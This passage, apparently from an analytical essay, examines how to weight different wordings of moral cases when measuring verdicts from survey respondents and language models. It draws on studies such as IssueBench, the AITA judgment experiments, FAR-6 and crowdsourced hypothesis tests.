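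With realistic profiles, women running for Congress are at a disadvantage as Republicans and at a clear advantage as Democrats, although the original experiment seemed to show that gender makes no difference. For presidential candidates, the uniform estimate was −2.42 points, and realistic profiles hardly changed it because gender interacted little with the other attributes.

For the lower two rows, De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the old answers, treated it as the truth, and simulated experiments with realistic profiles. The intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty in the fitted model. When the researchers reweighted the old data directly, the estimates for all candidates were similar (−2.87 and +2.84), but both intervals included zero. The reversal between the parties is a good reason to run the experiment again with realistic profiles, but it is weaker evidence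 about how large the effects are.

They recommend building the target distribution into an experiment from the start and offer three designs. The first draws whole profiles from the target population. The second sets the frequency of each attribute separately and combines them at random, which requires only that no three attributes interact. The third keeps the attribute of interest uniform and draws the rest from the target distribution.

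For wordings, the first design means drawing real questions at random and putting them to respondents. Pooling the answers is then correct, because the number of answers to each wording follows how often it is used. In other studies, that number sets the weights by accident. The second design means setting how often a question has a first-person narrator, uses "kill" or asks for a yes or no, and mixing these features independently. The separate frequencies are then enough only if no two features interact. This condition is stricter than the one for the AMCE, because an averaged verdict is a level and not a difference.

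Reweighting answers that have already been collected reduces precision. De la Cuesta and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For example, if 300 answers are split evenly between two wordings that people use 90% and 10% of the time, the reweighted answers are about as informative as 183 answers drawn in those proportions.

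The parallel is limited because a candidate's position on abortion matters to voters, whereas a wording is by assumption irrelevant to the verdict. Realistic profiles are better because they describe the candidates voters really face, but a common wording doesn't describe the case better than a rare one in the same sense. It is also much easier to list the members of Congress than the ways people describe a moral problem.

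Matching the distribution of wordings does not make an experiment realistic in other respects. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that an experiment draws attention to the few attributes on the page, which people might overlook elsewhere. Their model implies that effects in experiments can be larger than in life, have the opposite sign, or rank differently in importance. They cite a study in which voters punished corruption in a survey experiment but did not when given the same information about their own mayor. Respondents to a vignette may likewise notice "saved" or "die" more than someone skimming the news would.

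### Estimating how often people use a wording

Chatbot logs are the most direct record of how people phrase questions to language models. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used such logs to test which stances models take when users ask for help writing about political issues. They wanted to replace the multiple-choice questions common in earlier work, which bear little resemblance to what users ask.

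They started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five public datasets. Filters for language and topic cut these to 408,100, and a classifier then picked out 32,100 about political issues. From clusters of similar prompts they extracted 212 issues, such as "AI regulation". They identified 8,700 of the 32,100 prompts as requests for writing and had annotators replace the issue in each with a blank, keeping the user's spelling and punctuation. One resulting template is "Write me a poeem about" followed by the blank. The annotators produced 5,362 templates, 3,916 of them unique.

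Combining every template with every issue in three versions (neutral, positive and negative) gives 2,490,576 prompts. Röttger and colleagues ran a subset with 1,000 templates on eight models from late 2024, sampling five responses per prompt. Each model took a single stance in at least half of its responses on 70% or more of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues.

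Real users wrote the templates, but each template counts once no matter how many users wrote it, so the weights are not frequencies. Given the number of repeats, the total variation distance between equal weights and weights by count is between 0.17, if every repeated template occurred twice, and about 0.27, if one template accounts for all the repeats. If a model's support for an issue ranged from 20% under some templates to 80% under others, the two averages could differ by up to 16 points, though the gap would usually be much smaller. Only exact repeats were merged, so common types of request still have more templates than rare ones.

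Crossing every template with every issue also creates combinations that few people would write. For example, one template asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap", and the benchmark includes a version about domestic violence. Such combinations are like the Republican candidates who favour abortion rights. They matter only if the model's stance on an issue depends on the format.

Counting the repeats would not have settled the weights, because the logs are also a selected sample. More than half of the prompts come from a single website where people try out different models, and more than a third come from a service that gave free access in exchange for the conversations. Some users send the same prompt repeatedly. Röttger and colleagues removed 94 of their 396 clusters as spam because they consisted of near-identical prompts from one dataset. Removing them is sensible, but it means deciding that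 some frequencies don't count. A researcher could also count users instead of prompts, which would limit the influence of any one person.

Text corpora, such as collections of newspapers or web pages, cover a wider range of moral questions than chatbot logs. But they contain published writing, which is often more careful than speech, and they seldom include how many people read each text. Forums where people ask for moral advice contain questions closer to the relevant ones, but the people who post there want strangers to judge them and word their posts with that in mind.

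A researcher could also weight each paraphrase by the probability a language model assigns it, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. This favors short paraphrases, because each extra word multiplies the result by a number below 1. If words have a probability of about 0.1 on average, a paraphrase with three more words gets a thousandth of the weight. Long sentences are rarer as exact strings, but each paraphrase on the researcher's list has to stand for all the sentences like it, and a type of wording with many long variants may be common even though each variant is rare. The researcher would need the total probability of each type, which requires sampling many descriptions of the case and sorting them by type.

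The probabilities also depend on the text the model learned from and on any later training, which usually teaches it to write like an assistant rather than a user. Results from a related task are a reason for caution. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies with language models in place of the respondents, giving each artificial respondent the demographic details of a real one. The models often came close to how frequently people chose each single attribute, but did poorly on whole profiles and effect sizes, and their results varied from model to model. The researchers deliberately used older, cheaper models, so newer ones may do better. Still, a model could be right about how often people write "save" and how often they use the first person, but wrong about how often they do both together.

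### Verdicts and advice

A study of everyday conflicts shows how much the choice of target population can matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave the posts, and altered versions of them, to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

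Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 1,200 texts for one comparison. In the verdict-first form, the model had to choose one of five labels (the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict) and then explain its choice. In the unstructured form, it got only the text, with no instructions, and another model sorted its reply under the same labels. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of verdict-first answers and 9.2% of unstructured ones. About 21% of the unstructured replies contained no verdict, but leaving those out would raise the 9.2% to only about 12%, so they don't explain the gap. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that the unstructured replies tended to offer support and practical advice.

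With equal weights on the verdict-first and unstructured forms, the models blame the narrator alone in 24% of answers. If nine encounters in ten are unstructured, the figure is 12%. The choice between these weightings depends on which form is closer to ordinary use, which the study didn't test. The unstructured form looks closer for someone who confides in a chatbot, since hardly anyone ends an account of a quarrel with a list of five labels. But the texts are long forum posts, and many chatbot users might write less, ask directly who was right, or argue with the first reply. For a company that uses a model to sort complaints into categories, the verdict-first form is the ordinary one.

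Neither percentage is a real-life rate of blame, even for its own form of question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced the 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. Across all the original posts, the models blamed the other party alone in 55.6% of verdicts. A forecast therefore needs realistic frequencies for the disputes as well as for the forms of question. Sorting free-form replies into labels adds more uncertainty. Two people labelled 100 of these replies and agreed on 66% when using all five labels, and on 89% when judging only whether the narrator bore any blame.

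The study suggests that it is worth estimating carefully how often people use each type of narrator and form of question, but that researchers can probably ignore how often people add small details. Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same question was asked again. Retelling the story in neutral first-person or third-person language changed 24.3%, and removing the instructions changed 55%.

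### What a speaker's wording reveals

People choose their words for reasons, and listeners can often infer those reasons. Someone who saw a full glass before half of it was drunk is more likely to call it half empty than someone who saw it being filled. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie used the term "information leakage" for the way a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can carry information. A listener who hears that a programme will save 200 people may reasonably suspect that the speaker favours it. This is one way to defend the view of Flusberg and colleagues that framing effects are a sensible response to different messages.

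If it is right, frequency weights bring the speakers' opinions into the average. Suppose a proportion q of speakers favour the certain programme in the disease problem. Those who do use the lives-saved wording 80% of the time, and the others use it 30% of the time. Its weight is 0.3 + 0.5q, and the share of listeners who choose the certain programme is

V = 0.22 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.5q) = 0.37 + 0.25q

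If 40% of speakers favour the programme, the average is 47%. If 60% do, it is 52%. The listeners and their answers to each wording are the same in both cases, but the majority among them changes because the speakers' opinions do. q drops out of the weights only when supporters use each wording as often as opponents do.

IssueBench gives an extreme example, because some of its prompts state the user's position outright. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt asked about the issue "being good", and mostly negative ones on 197 when it asked about the issue "being bad". So on at least 152 issues, the model's stance followed the user's. An average weighted by how often each prompt is used would largely measure how many users wanted each kind of text. Röttger and colleagues avoid this by reporting the three versions of the prompts separately.

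Language models also respond to subtler signs of what a speaker thinks. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, a man ended his post by asking whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the posts, adding this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and adding that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3. The researchers accept that such additions may be evidence as well as rhetoric, since other people's opinions can bear on who was at fault.

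When an experimenter assigns wordings at random, the wording no longer reflects the speaker's opinion, though respondents may still infer an opinion from it. In ordinary life the wording does reflect the speaker's opinion, and the inference is often correct. The verdict share under a common wording then depends on both what listeners value and what they have learned about the speaker. This makes the average a poor measure of values, but it doesn't make it worse at predicting what listeners will say, because they will be drawing the same inferences.

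### Campaigns and communities

Frequency measures how often people use a wording, not whether the wording is fair. If every newspaper adopts a slanted description of a case, that description gets all the weight and a neutral one gets none. Opponents of the American estate tax have spent years calling it the death tax, and under frequency weighting each repetition would give their wording more weight. In the disease problem, a campaign that raised the lives-saved wording from 50% to 60% of use would reverse the majority without changing anybody's answer to either wording.

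Weighting wordings by common usage differs from letting the public vote on how to describe its own problems, because speakers have unequal audiences and few of them choose a phrase thinking that they are helping to settle a moral question. There is also no fixed group of speakers to count. Usage differs between communities and languages, so a researcher who draws on English prompts, as Röttger and colleagues did, has decided whose words count.

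Differences between communities also cause a technical problem. Suppose two communities of equal size use different wordings, and each is more likely to approve of an act when it hears its usual wording.

| | Community A | Community B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of wording 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Approval under wording 1 | 70% | 20% |
| Approval under wording 2 | 30% | 60% |
| Approval in a typical encounter | 66% | 56% |

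Approval in a typical encounter is 61% overall. A researcher who measures the frequencies and the verdict shares separately, each over the whole population, finds that both wordings have 50% of the use and 45% approval. Her average is 45%, a majority on the other side. She has combined the right frequencies with the right shares and still gone wrong, because most people who approve under wording 1 are the ones who usually hear it. To avoid the mistake she has to weight each wording within each community:

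V = Σ_c m_c · Σ_f w_f|c · p_f,c

Here m_c is community c's share of all encounters, w_f|c is the frequency of framing f within that community, and p_f,c is the verdict share for that framing in that community. A study that assigns wordings at random across the whole population can still estimate every p_f,c if it records each person's community and includes enough people from each.

### Forecasting a stated population

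These objections don't apply when frequency weights are used for forecasting. Slanted wordings, campaigns and the opinions that speakers reveal will all affect what people in a given population say when they next meet the case, so a forecast that left them out would be worse. Scherrer and colleagues' doubt about finding a natural distribution concerns estimation, and a company that runs a chatbot can reduce it by sampling its users' questions.

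The forecaster must state whose encounters she is predicting, in which languages, over what period, and whether she counts speakers or listeners. These conditions need not be current ones. De la Cuesta and colleagues, in their second example, reanalysed a study of how much it helps a candidate to belong to the voter's own party. The effect was 62 points if each of the other facts about a candidate appeared 20% of the time and 38 points if each appeared 80% of the time. Neither distribution came from data about real voters, but each is a fair basis for a forecast about the conditions it describes. A forecaster could likewise predict verdicts for a public that has just been through a campaign.

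An average forecast can also hide rare cases. A wording that makes up one question in a thousand barely affects V(w), but a service that answers a million questions a day will receive that wording a thousand times. Anyone who wants to know how often a model will give a harmful verdict also needs the shares for the rare wordings.

Sometimes the frequencies are known exactly. In a referendum every voter reads the same ballot question, so a pollster predicting the result should give that wording a weight of 1, however biased it is. A critic can accept her forecast and still think the question should have been worded differently.

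## Wordings chosen by experts

Researchers who put moral cases to a survey or a model have to choose among many possible wordings, and their choice is already a weighting. The wordings they reject get zero weight, however often people use them, and the wordings they keep share all the weight, usually equally. Scherrer and colleagues made such a choice when they wrote the three MoralChoice templates by hand.

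Suppose an expert removes a wording with weight w_f and share p_f, and scales up the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1. The averaged verdict V changes by

w_f · (V − p_f) / (1 − w_f)

When an expert removes a wording, the average moves away from that wording's share. In the disease problem, 72% choose the certain programme when the wording describes lives saved, 22% when it describes lives lost, and an imagined 55% when it states both outcomes. With equal weights, the average is just under 50%. If she drops the lives-lost wording because it seems alarming, the average rises to 63.5%.

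Experts usually defend their selections as neutral or balanced. Neutral language avoids words that already contain a verdict, such as "murder". This works when nearly everyone recognises that a word is loaded. But "saved" and "die" are ordinary, accurate words that still affect people's answers. We also can't tell from the answers which wording is neutral. If 47% of people choose the certain programme under a new wording, midway between the shares for the other two, that wording could be neutral, or it could be slanted towards the gamble in a population that really prefers the certain programme.

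The expert accepts that each wording may be slanted, pairs it with an opposite, and gives both the same weight, so balance doesn't require a neutral wording.

### Asking every question both ways

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, built a test of language models, FAR-6, on this principle. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages, on up to 105 short stories per language (45 in Korean and French). Most of the stories come from a published collection in which people had rated how wrong each act was, and the researchers wrote the other 20. They asked about each act with several pairs of opposed terms, such as "wrong" and "right" or "oppose" and "support", and asked every question once with each term. They also varied the form of the question and the kind of answer, which could be a free sentence, a reply beginning with "yes" or "no", or a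 letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did". They presented the letters in both orders.

To combine the two wordings, they pick a reference statement, for example that what Finn did was wrong. Then q_p is the share of clear replies that assert this statement when the question names its term ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), and q_np is the share that assert it when the question names the opposite term ("Was what Finn did right?"). For replies that begin with yes or no, a "no" to "right?" counts as saying that the act was wrong. The judgment s and the wording bias b are

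s = (q_p + q_np) / 2

b = (q_p − q_np) / 2

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "wrong?" 60% of the time and "yes" to "right?" 18% of the time. Then q_p is 60%, q_np is 82%, s is 71% and b is −11 points. The judgment s is the averaged verdict V(w) with a weight of one half on each wording. If the "wrong?" question has a weight of w instead, the average is

V = s + (2w − 1) · b

The weights can therefore reverse the majority only if s differs from 50% by less than the size of b. When b is −11 points, s must be between 39% and 61%. If s is 55%, for instance, the majority disappears once "wrong?" has more than 73% of the weight. In the disease problem, where b is 25 points, the range is 25% to 75%.

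Huang and colleagues measured three answering habits that don't depend on the story. The table gives each habit's average for plain questions, with the lowest and highest averages for any one model.

| Habit | Average | Range across the eight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording bias b in yes-or-no answers (negative means a preference for "no") | −0.11 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| Preference for the second of two lettered statements | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.12 |
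| Preference for the lettered statement that contains the term in the question | +0.08 | +0.02 to +0.20 |

A figure of +0.05 for the second statement means that the models chose it about 55% of the time and the other statement about 45%. Every model preferred "no" in every language.

The yes-or-no and named-term habits have opposite effects. When a model must begin with yes or no, asking whether an act was wrong makes it less likely to call the act wrong, because it tends to answer "no". When it picks a lettered statement, the same question makes it more likely to call the act wrong, because it tends to pick the statement that repeats the word "wrong". An expert who judged the question slanted towards condemnation would therefore be right only about the lettered format. Balancing the two terms removes the need to know which way a question is slanted, provided the two halves are mirror images.

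### What equal halves assume

Let t be the share that would call the act wrong if the wording had no influence. Suppose asking "wrong?" lowers this share by x and asking "right?" raises it by y, so that q_p = t − x and q_np = t + y. Then

s = t + (y − x) / 2

b = −(x + y) / 2

The judgment s equals t only if x equals y, and the average of 47% in the disease problem had to meet the same condition. The error in s depends on the difference between the two pushes, but the answers show only their sum, through b.

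For a general preference for "no", the assumption sounds safe, because the same habit acts on both questions. But the pushes needn't be equal even then. Suppose that a model turns each "yes" it would have given into a "no" with probability h. If h is 22%, then b is −11 points whatever the case. If 90% of its uninfluenced answers would call an act wrong, "wrong?" gets 90% × 0.78, or 70% "yes". "Right?" should get 10% "yes" and gets 8%, which counts as 92% for "wrong". One push is about 20 points and the other about 2, because a habit of replacing "yes" has little to replace when "yes" is already rare. The balanced score is 81%, not 90%. In general,

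s − 50% = (1 − h) × (t − 50%)

so this habit pulls the balanced score towards 50% without ever taking it past. Someone who wants only the majority verdict can trust s here, and someone who wants to know how strong the majority is should expect s to understate it.

If the models' habit worked as above, b would be the same for every story, but Huang and colleagues found that the preference for "no" was larger for acceptable acts than for clear violations. This may be because "right" and "wrong" aren't exhaustive. A model may judge an act acceptable but avoid calling it "right" if it treats the word as praise. Suppose it never says "yes" to "wrong?" and says "yes" to "right?" 60% of the time. Its balanced score would be 20% condemnation, although it has never called the act wrong. Part of b would then be a real judgment that the act was neither right nor wrong, and part of s would be an artefact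 of the counting rule. Huang and colleagues warn that s and b are "not pure judgment and pure bias".

They guard against some of this by having another model read each free reply in full and record whether it takes a side. Replies that take both sides or neither get zero weight in the shares, which excluded about 15% of free sentences and 1% of lettered answers. MoralChoice instead counted a missing answer as an even split.

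The choice of opposed terms matters too. When Huang and colleagues kept the model and language fixed and changed the pair of terms, the lettered scores for the stories had a median correlation of 0.82 with the scores under the original pair. When they kept the terms and changed the model, the median correlation was 0.72. Replacing "wrong" and "right" with "oppose" and "support" changed the pattern of verdicts less than replacing the model did, but not by much. In most languages they average over four pairs, but someone still chose those four, and even a perfectly balanced pair doesn't show what scores the omitted pairs would have produced.

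The researchers also chose which translations to use. They produced four machine translations of each story for each language, and an automatic screen flagged 184 of them. The researchers read the flagged translations and held back 71. Native speakers reviewed the questions and stories in four of the languages but not in Korean or French.

They recommend against scoring the opening word of a reply to a negative question, and this exclusion is unusually well justified. When the question is "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", "yes" can mean either that it was wrong or that it wasn't, depending on the language and the speaker. They first scored these replies by a fixed rule that took "yes" to affirm the term in the question. The resulting score contradicted the rest of the model's reply in 31% of cases, against 3% for plain questions, and asking with both terms didn't fix this. Native speakers who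 checked 400 of the replies in four languages agreed with the model's reading of them in 95.5% of cases, so the evidence for the misreading is strong, and it doesn't depend on which moral verdict anyone prefers. Experts who drop a wording of the disease problem have no similar check, because a participant who chooses the certain programme doesn't go on to explain whether the word "saved" misled them.

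### When several teams choose

If careful experts tended to write equivalent materials, it would matter little whose a researcher used. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) came close to testing whether experts do this. They recruited 15 teams of researchers, and up to 13 teams designed a study for each of five questions, mostly about moral judgment. One question was whether people think better or worse of someone who keeps working without needing the money. Earlier scenarios had featured a kitchen worker who goes on peeling potatoes after winning the lottery. The teams didn't see one another's designs, the original method or the original result. They produced 64 sets of materials, and Landy and colleagues randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to them in two rounds.

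In the first round, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five questions. In the second round, with new participants, this happened for three. The narrowest range of results for any question was d = −0.37 to d = +0.26.

The table shows how much the designs differed in the first round for the four questions with results in Cohen's d. The third column gives the standard deviation of the true effect across designs, after removing sampling error. The last column converts this into the share of possible designs whose true effect would be in the opposite direction to the average, assuming effects follow a bell curve.

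| Question | Average effect (d) | Spread between designs | Designs with the opposite effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do people admit to automatic prejudice? | 0.07 | 0.53 | 45% |
| Do extreme first offers reduce trust in a negotiator? | 1.04 | 0.78 | 9% |
| Do people morally praise needless work? | 0.33 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Do a sport's own rules against drugs matter more to people than the law? | 0.07 | 0.20 | 36% |

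For needless work, then, the average across teams supports moral praise, but about one design in seven would show the opposite effect. A researcher who used one team's materials wouldn't know whether hers was one of those designs, and she couldn't find out by repeating the study, because the results for the 64 sets of materials correlated at 0.92 between the two rounds. When Landy and colleagues combined the rounds, all five original findings replicated with the original materials, while the average over all the designs supported only two.

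The question about prejudice shows how a wording can produce a stable but misleading result. The original questionnaire asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I sometimes have prejudiced feelings", and on average they did. When the other teams' questions were included with the original ones, the average effect was zero. Landy and colleagues suspect that qualifiers like "sometimes" and "at times" made it easy to agree.

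Choosing better experts would not have removed the spread in effect sizes. The research question predicted the size of the effect, but the team that designed the materials did not, although the teams ranged from doctoral students to full professors. Leaving out the 18 sets of materials that independent scientists rated least informative also changed the overall conclusions little.

These studies measured effects, such as the difference in praise between two characters, and the teams varied whole scenarios as well as wording. Rewording a fixed case could therefore produce a much smaller spread than designing a study from scratch. However, Landy and colleagues recruited the teams through their own professional networks and allowed only short online questionnaires, which should have made the designs more alike than usual.

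They also point out that researchers' theories can shape the scenarios they write. Those who think moral judgment is intuitive tend to use simple, emotional stories, while those who think it rests on reasoning tend to use complicated ones in which values conflict. An expert can select scenarios this way without being dishonest, and may not notice that she has done it.

Averaging over the teams needs weights as well. The usual method, random-effects meta-analysis, weights each design by

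1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the error from sampling people and τ is the spread between designs. For needless work, τ² is 0.09, while v is only around 0.007 for two groups of 300 people, so the weights are nearly equal and each team counts about the same. The teams play the part of the types of wording in the earlier scheme that gave each type equal weight. Inviting three more teams with the same theory of moral judgment would shift the average, so the person who sends the invitations sets the weights.

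### Are experts less affected by wording?

One might trust experts to choose wordings if wording influenced their own judgments less than other people's. The argument for trusting philosophers is that they are trained to notice irrelevant differences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) treat professional philosophers as a "best case" population for using principled reasoning in moral judgment.

Tobia and colleagues gave the case of the captain and the villagers to 62 philosophers with doctorates and to the 40 undergraduates whose answers appeared earlier. These are the shares who said the visitor was morally obligated to shoot one villager to save the rest.

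| Respondents | Visitor is "you" | Visitor is "Jim" | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates | 19% | 53% | 36% |
| Philosophers | 36% | 9% | 22.5% |
| Both groups, counted equally | 27.5% | 31% | 29% |

The change in wording shifted the philosophers' verdicts by 27 points and the undergraduates' by 34 in the opposite direction. If the two groups are weighted equally, these shifts nearly cancel out, so a test on a mixed sample could wrongly suggest that the choice between these wordings doesn't matter.

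The reversal is also a reason to be cautious about letting experts choose wordings, because they may react to a wording differently from the people who will answer the question. A philosopher who tried both versions on colleagues would find that "Jim" makes them reluctant to require the killing, and might choose her wording accordingly. Among the undergraduates, "Jim" had the opposite effect.

However, the result may not be robust. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes a later study with greater statistical power that compared moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. The "you" effect was not significant in either group. On a strict criterion, only the disease problem's wording affected the philosophers, while laypeople also responded to "saving" and "killing". On a looser criterion, three of the five framings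 affected philosophers and four affected laypeople. Ethicists may be somewhat less sensitive to framing than other people, though an effect that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. Because all the philosophers in this study were moral philosophers, it also answers one objection to the study by Tobia and colleagues, who surveyed philosophers of every kind and conceded that ethicists might do better.

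The evidence on the order of cases is less favourable to experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked four groups about general principles and about pairs of cases, where a person dies from someone's act in one case and from an omission in the other. In Demaree-Cotton's table of their results, the first figure in each cell comes from one order of the cases and the second from another.

| Group | Act and omission equally good or bad (a case about oxygen) | Act and omission equally good or bad (a case about a vest) | Killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect |
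| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-academics | 21% / 37% | 44% / 33% | 46% / 53% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 18% / 34% | 42% / 23% | 51% / 55% |
| Philosophers | 17% / 29% | 38% / 25% | 62% / 46% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate in ethics | 20% / 29% | 38% / 17% | 59% / 40% |

Changing the order shifted the philosophers' verdicts on the two cases by 12 and 13 points, and those of non-academics by 16 and 11. The last column is more surprising, because it concerns an abstract principle that philosophers discuss, the doctrine of double effect. The principle was endorsed by 62% of philosophers who had judged side-effect killings first and 46% of those who had judged killings as a means first. For non-academics the gap was only 7 points, in the other direction. The philosophers' endorsement has a tipping weight of 25% on the order with side-effect cases first. The 19-point gap among the ethicists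 was not statistically significant.

Perhaps philosophers work harder than others to keep their principles consistent with the verdicts they have just given. If so, training could make people's principles more vulnerable to order effects, since they would fit those principles to early verdicts that order had already influenced. The data don't test this explanation.

The findings against philosophers don't show that they lack expertise. Buckwalter argues in *Intuition Fail* that the well-known limits of genuine experts in other fields could also explain these findings. A chess master can misjudge a position and still be an expert, but chess has an independent test of skill. Tobia and colleagues observe that moral claims have no generally accepted test, and that most of the methods philosophers favor themselves rely on moral intuitions. This makes it hard to show that philosophers judge more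 reliably even when no wording is misleading them.

Experts who are swayed by a wording may also still be able to tell that it will sway others, just as a person who can't resist an advertisement may be good at explaining how it works. Landy and colleagues tested this ability more directly by showing the materials to 141 scientists, who predicted the result of each design. The average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the effects that the 64 designs produced. Most of this correlation came from knowing which hypotheses were likely to hold up, but the scientists also did better than chance at predicting which designs would give larger effects for the same question. So experts have some skill at predicting the effects of a set of materials, and they could use it either to avoid slanted wordings or to pick them.

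### Deciding what counts as the same case

An expert who balances "you" against "Jim" must first decide that they are two wordings of one case. Demaree-Cotton doubts that they are, because people know more about themselves than about Jim, including how killing a person would affect them afterwards.

Tobia and colleagues anticipate a form of this objection, on which the change of person is irrelevant in itself but goes along with something that matters. For instance, philosophers might believe that they act from better motives than ordinary people like Jim. Tobia and colleagues reply that a defender of philosophers' judgments must then show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true. They know of no direct evidence on either point, and cite work suggesting that ethicists behave no better than other philosophers.

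Their reply is effective against a defence of philosophers' expertise, but it doesn't settle how to weight the wordings, because a respondent with a false belief about their own motives would still see the two versions as different cases. The reversal is harder for Demaree-Cotton to explain. Whatever people know about themselves but not about Jim would have to make undergraduates less inclined to see an obligation and philosophers more inclined. That is possible, since students and professors may have different self-images, but each group would need its own explanation.

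How the expert should weight the wordings depends on whether the identity of the agent can affect an obligation, which is itself a question in moral philosophy. If she thinks it can't, she should average both versions. If she thinks it can, she should give all the weight to the version that matches the question she wants to answer. A more neutral wording such as "a visitor" doesn't avoid the issue, because a visitor is a third person like Jim, so by choosing it she sides with those who want a verdict about someone else.

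Experts make the same kind of judgment in other selections that look purely linguistic. An expert who treats "wrong" and "right" as opposites must assume that every act is one or the other. If she treats "400 will die" as a rewording of "200 will be saved", she must assume that the presence of a rescuer makes no moral difference. These assumptions may be correct, but they don't follow from grammar, and a person who rejects one has a reason to reject her list.

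### Choosing in public

Defenders of expert selection can accept most of this but reply that every weighting involves judgment, and that a panel at least makes its judgments openly. A frequency count or a similarity score also depends on choices, about whose speech to count or how to measure distance, and readers may find these harder to spot than the choices in a list of ten sentences with a reason for each.

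Experts can also commit to their choices in advance. Landy and colleagues publicly registered their materials and analyses and promised to report the results of every design. Huang and colleagues sorted their stories into acceptable acts, contested acts and violations before running any model, and grouped their negative questions by grammar before looking at the answers. Such commitments stop experts from dropping a wording because its result was inconvenient. They offer less protection when experts can guess the result beforehand, as the forecasting study suggests some can.

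Opposed parties could check each other's guesses. Suppose supporters and opponents of the certain programme each nominate one wording of the disease problem, and the two wordings get equal weight. If the supporters propose the lives-saved wording and the opponents the lives-lost wording, average support for the programme is 47%. But each side now has a reason to look for a wording that favours it more. If the supporters find one that gets 82%, the average rises to 52% and the programme has a majority. The result then depends on which side is better at finding favourable wordings.

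Letting each party veto the other's nominations would limit this, especially if the objector had to name a fact that the wording misstates or leaves out. But a party could still veto every fair wording until only its favourites remained, so someone neutral would have to rule on the objections, and the parties would again need to find a neutral expert. Landy and colleagues avoided the contest by giving the teams questions that didn't reveal which answer the original researchers expected. That works for questions about how people behave, but less well in a moral dispute, where everybody knows which verdict each side wants. Many disputes also have more than two sides, and a group that nobody thought to invite gets no weight.

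A cheaper option is to publish the verdict share for every wording, including those the panel rejected. Readers who distrust the panel can then weight the shares themselves and see whether the majority changes. The panel does have to pay for answers it doesn't intend to use.

A fair procedure can answer the charge that somebody picked the weights to get a particular verdict, but it can't show that the weights are right. Two honest panels could follow the same procedure, choose different lists of wordings and get opposite majority verdicts. The teams in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* worked blind, under a public plan, and still produced significant results in both directions.

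## Weighting framings by how far they can be trusted

A laboratory that measures the same thing with several instruments relies most on the ones with the smallest errors. A researcher could treat framings in the same way and give the most weight to those that distort people's answers least. The simplest model of the distortion is

p_f = v + b_f

where v is the verdict share she is looking for, the one she would see if framing had no influence, and b_f is the bias of framing f. Since the weights add up to 1, the averaged verdict is

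V(w) = v + Σ_f w_f · b_f

The average equals v only if the weighted biases cancel, however many people answer.

### What the answers cannot show

With two framings, the researcher has two verdict shares and three unknowns (v and the two biases). If she adds 10 points to v and subtracts 10 points from each bias, the model predicts the same shares. In the disease problem, 72% choose the certain programme under the lives-saved wording and 22% under the lives-lost wording. A v of 47% with biases of +25 and −25 points fits these shares perfectly, and so does a v of 57% with biases of +15 and −35 points.

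| v | Bias of the lives-saved wording | Bias of the lives-lost wording | Weight on the lives-saved wording that recovers v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | +50 | 0 | 0% |
| 47% | +25 | −25 | 50% |
| 60% | +12 | −38 | 76% |
| 72% | 0 | −50 | 100% |
| 85% | −13 | −63 | none |

In the last row, both wordings make people more likely to choose the gamble, so v lies outside the range of the two shares and no weighted average of them can equal v.

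Testing more wordings doesn't solve the problem, because each new share comes with a new unknown bias. Statistical software gets a single answer by adding a rule about the biases. The usual rule is that they sum to zero, which makes v the equally weighted average. Another common rule sets the bias of one framing to zero, which makes v that framing's share. For any weighting w, the rule Σ_f w_f · b_f = 0 makes v equal to V(w). All these rules fit the data equally well, so a researcher who accepts the usual rule has chosen equal weights by convention.

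Some models instead treat the biases as random draws from a distribution centred on zero. If the biases have a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging 25 wordings gives a standard error of 4 points. But if wordings of this kind favour the certain programme by 10 points on average, the result will settle 10 points too high, and the small standard error will make it look trustworthy.

Adding more cases helps a little. If each framing had the same bias in every case, the researcher could learn how far apart two cases are, because the bias would cancel when she subtracted one from the other. To learn the level of either one, she would still need a case whose v she already knew. She could use cases on which everybody agrees, but framing probably has less influence there. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects shrank or vanished when people held strong attitudes.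 A bias measured on a clear case could therefore be much smaller than the bias on a difficult one.

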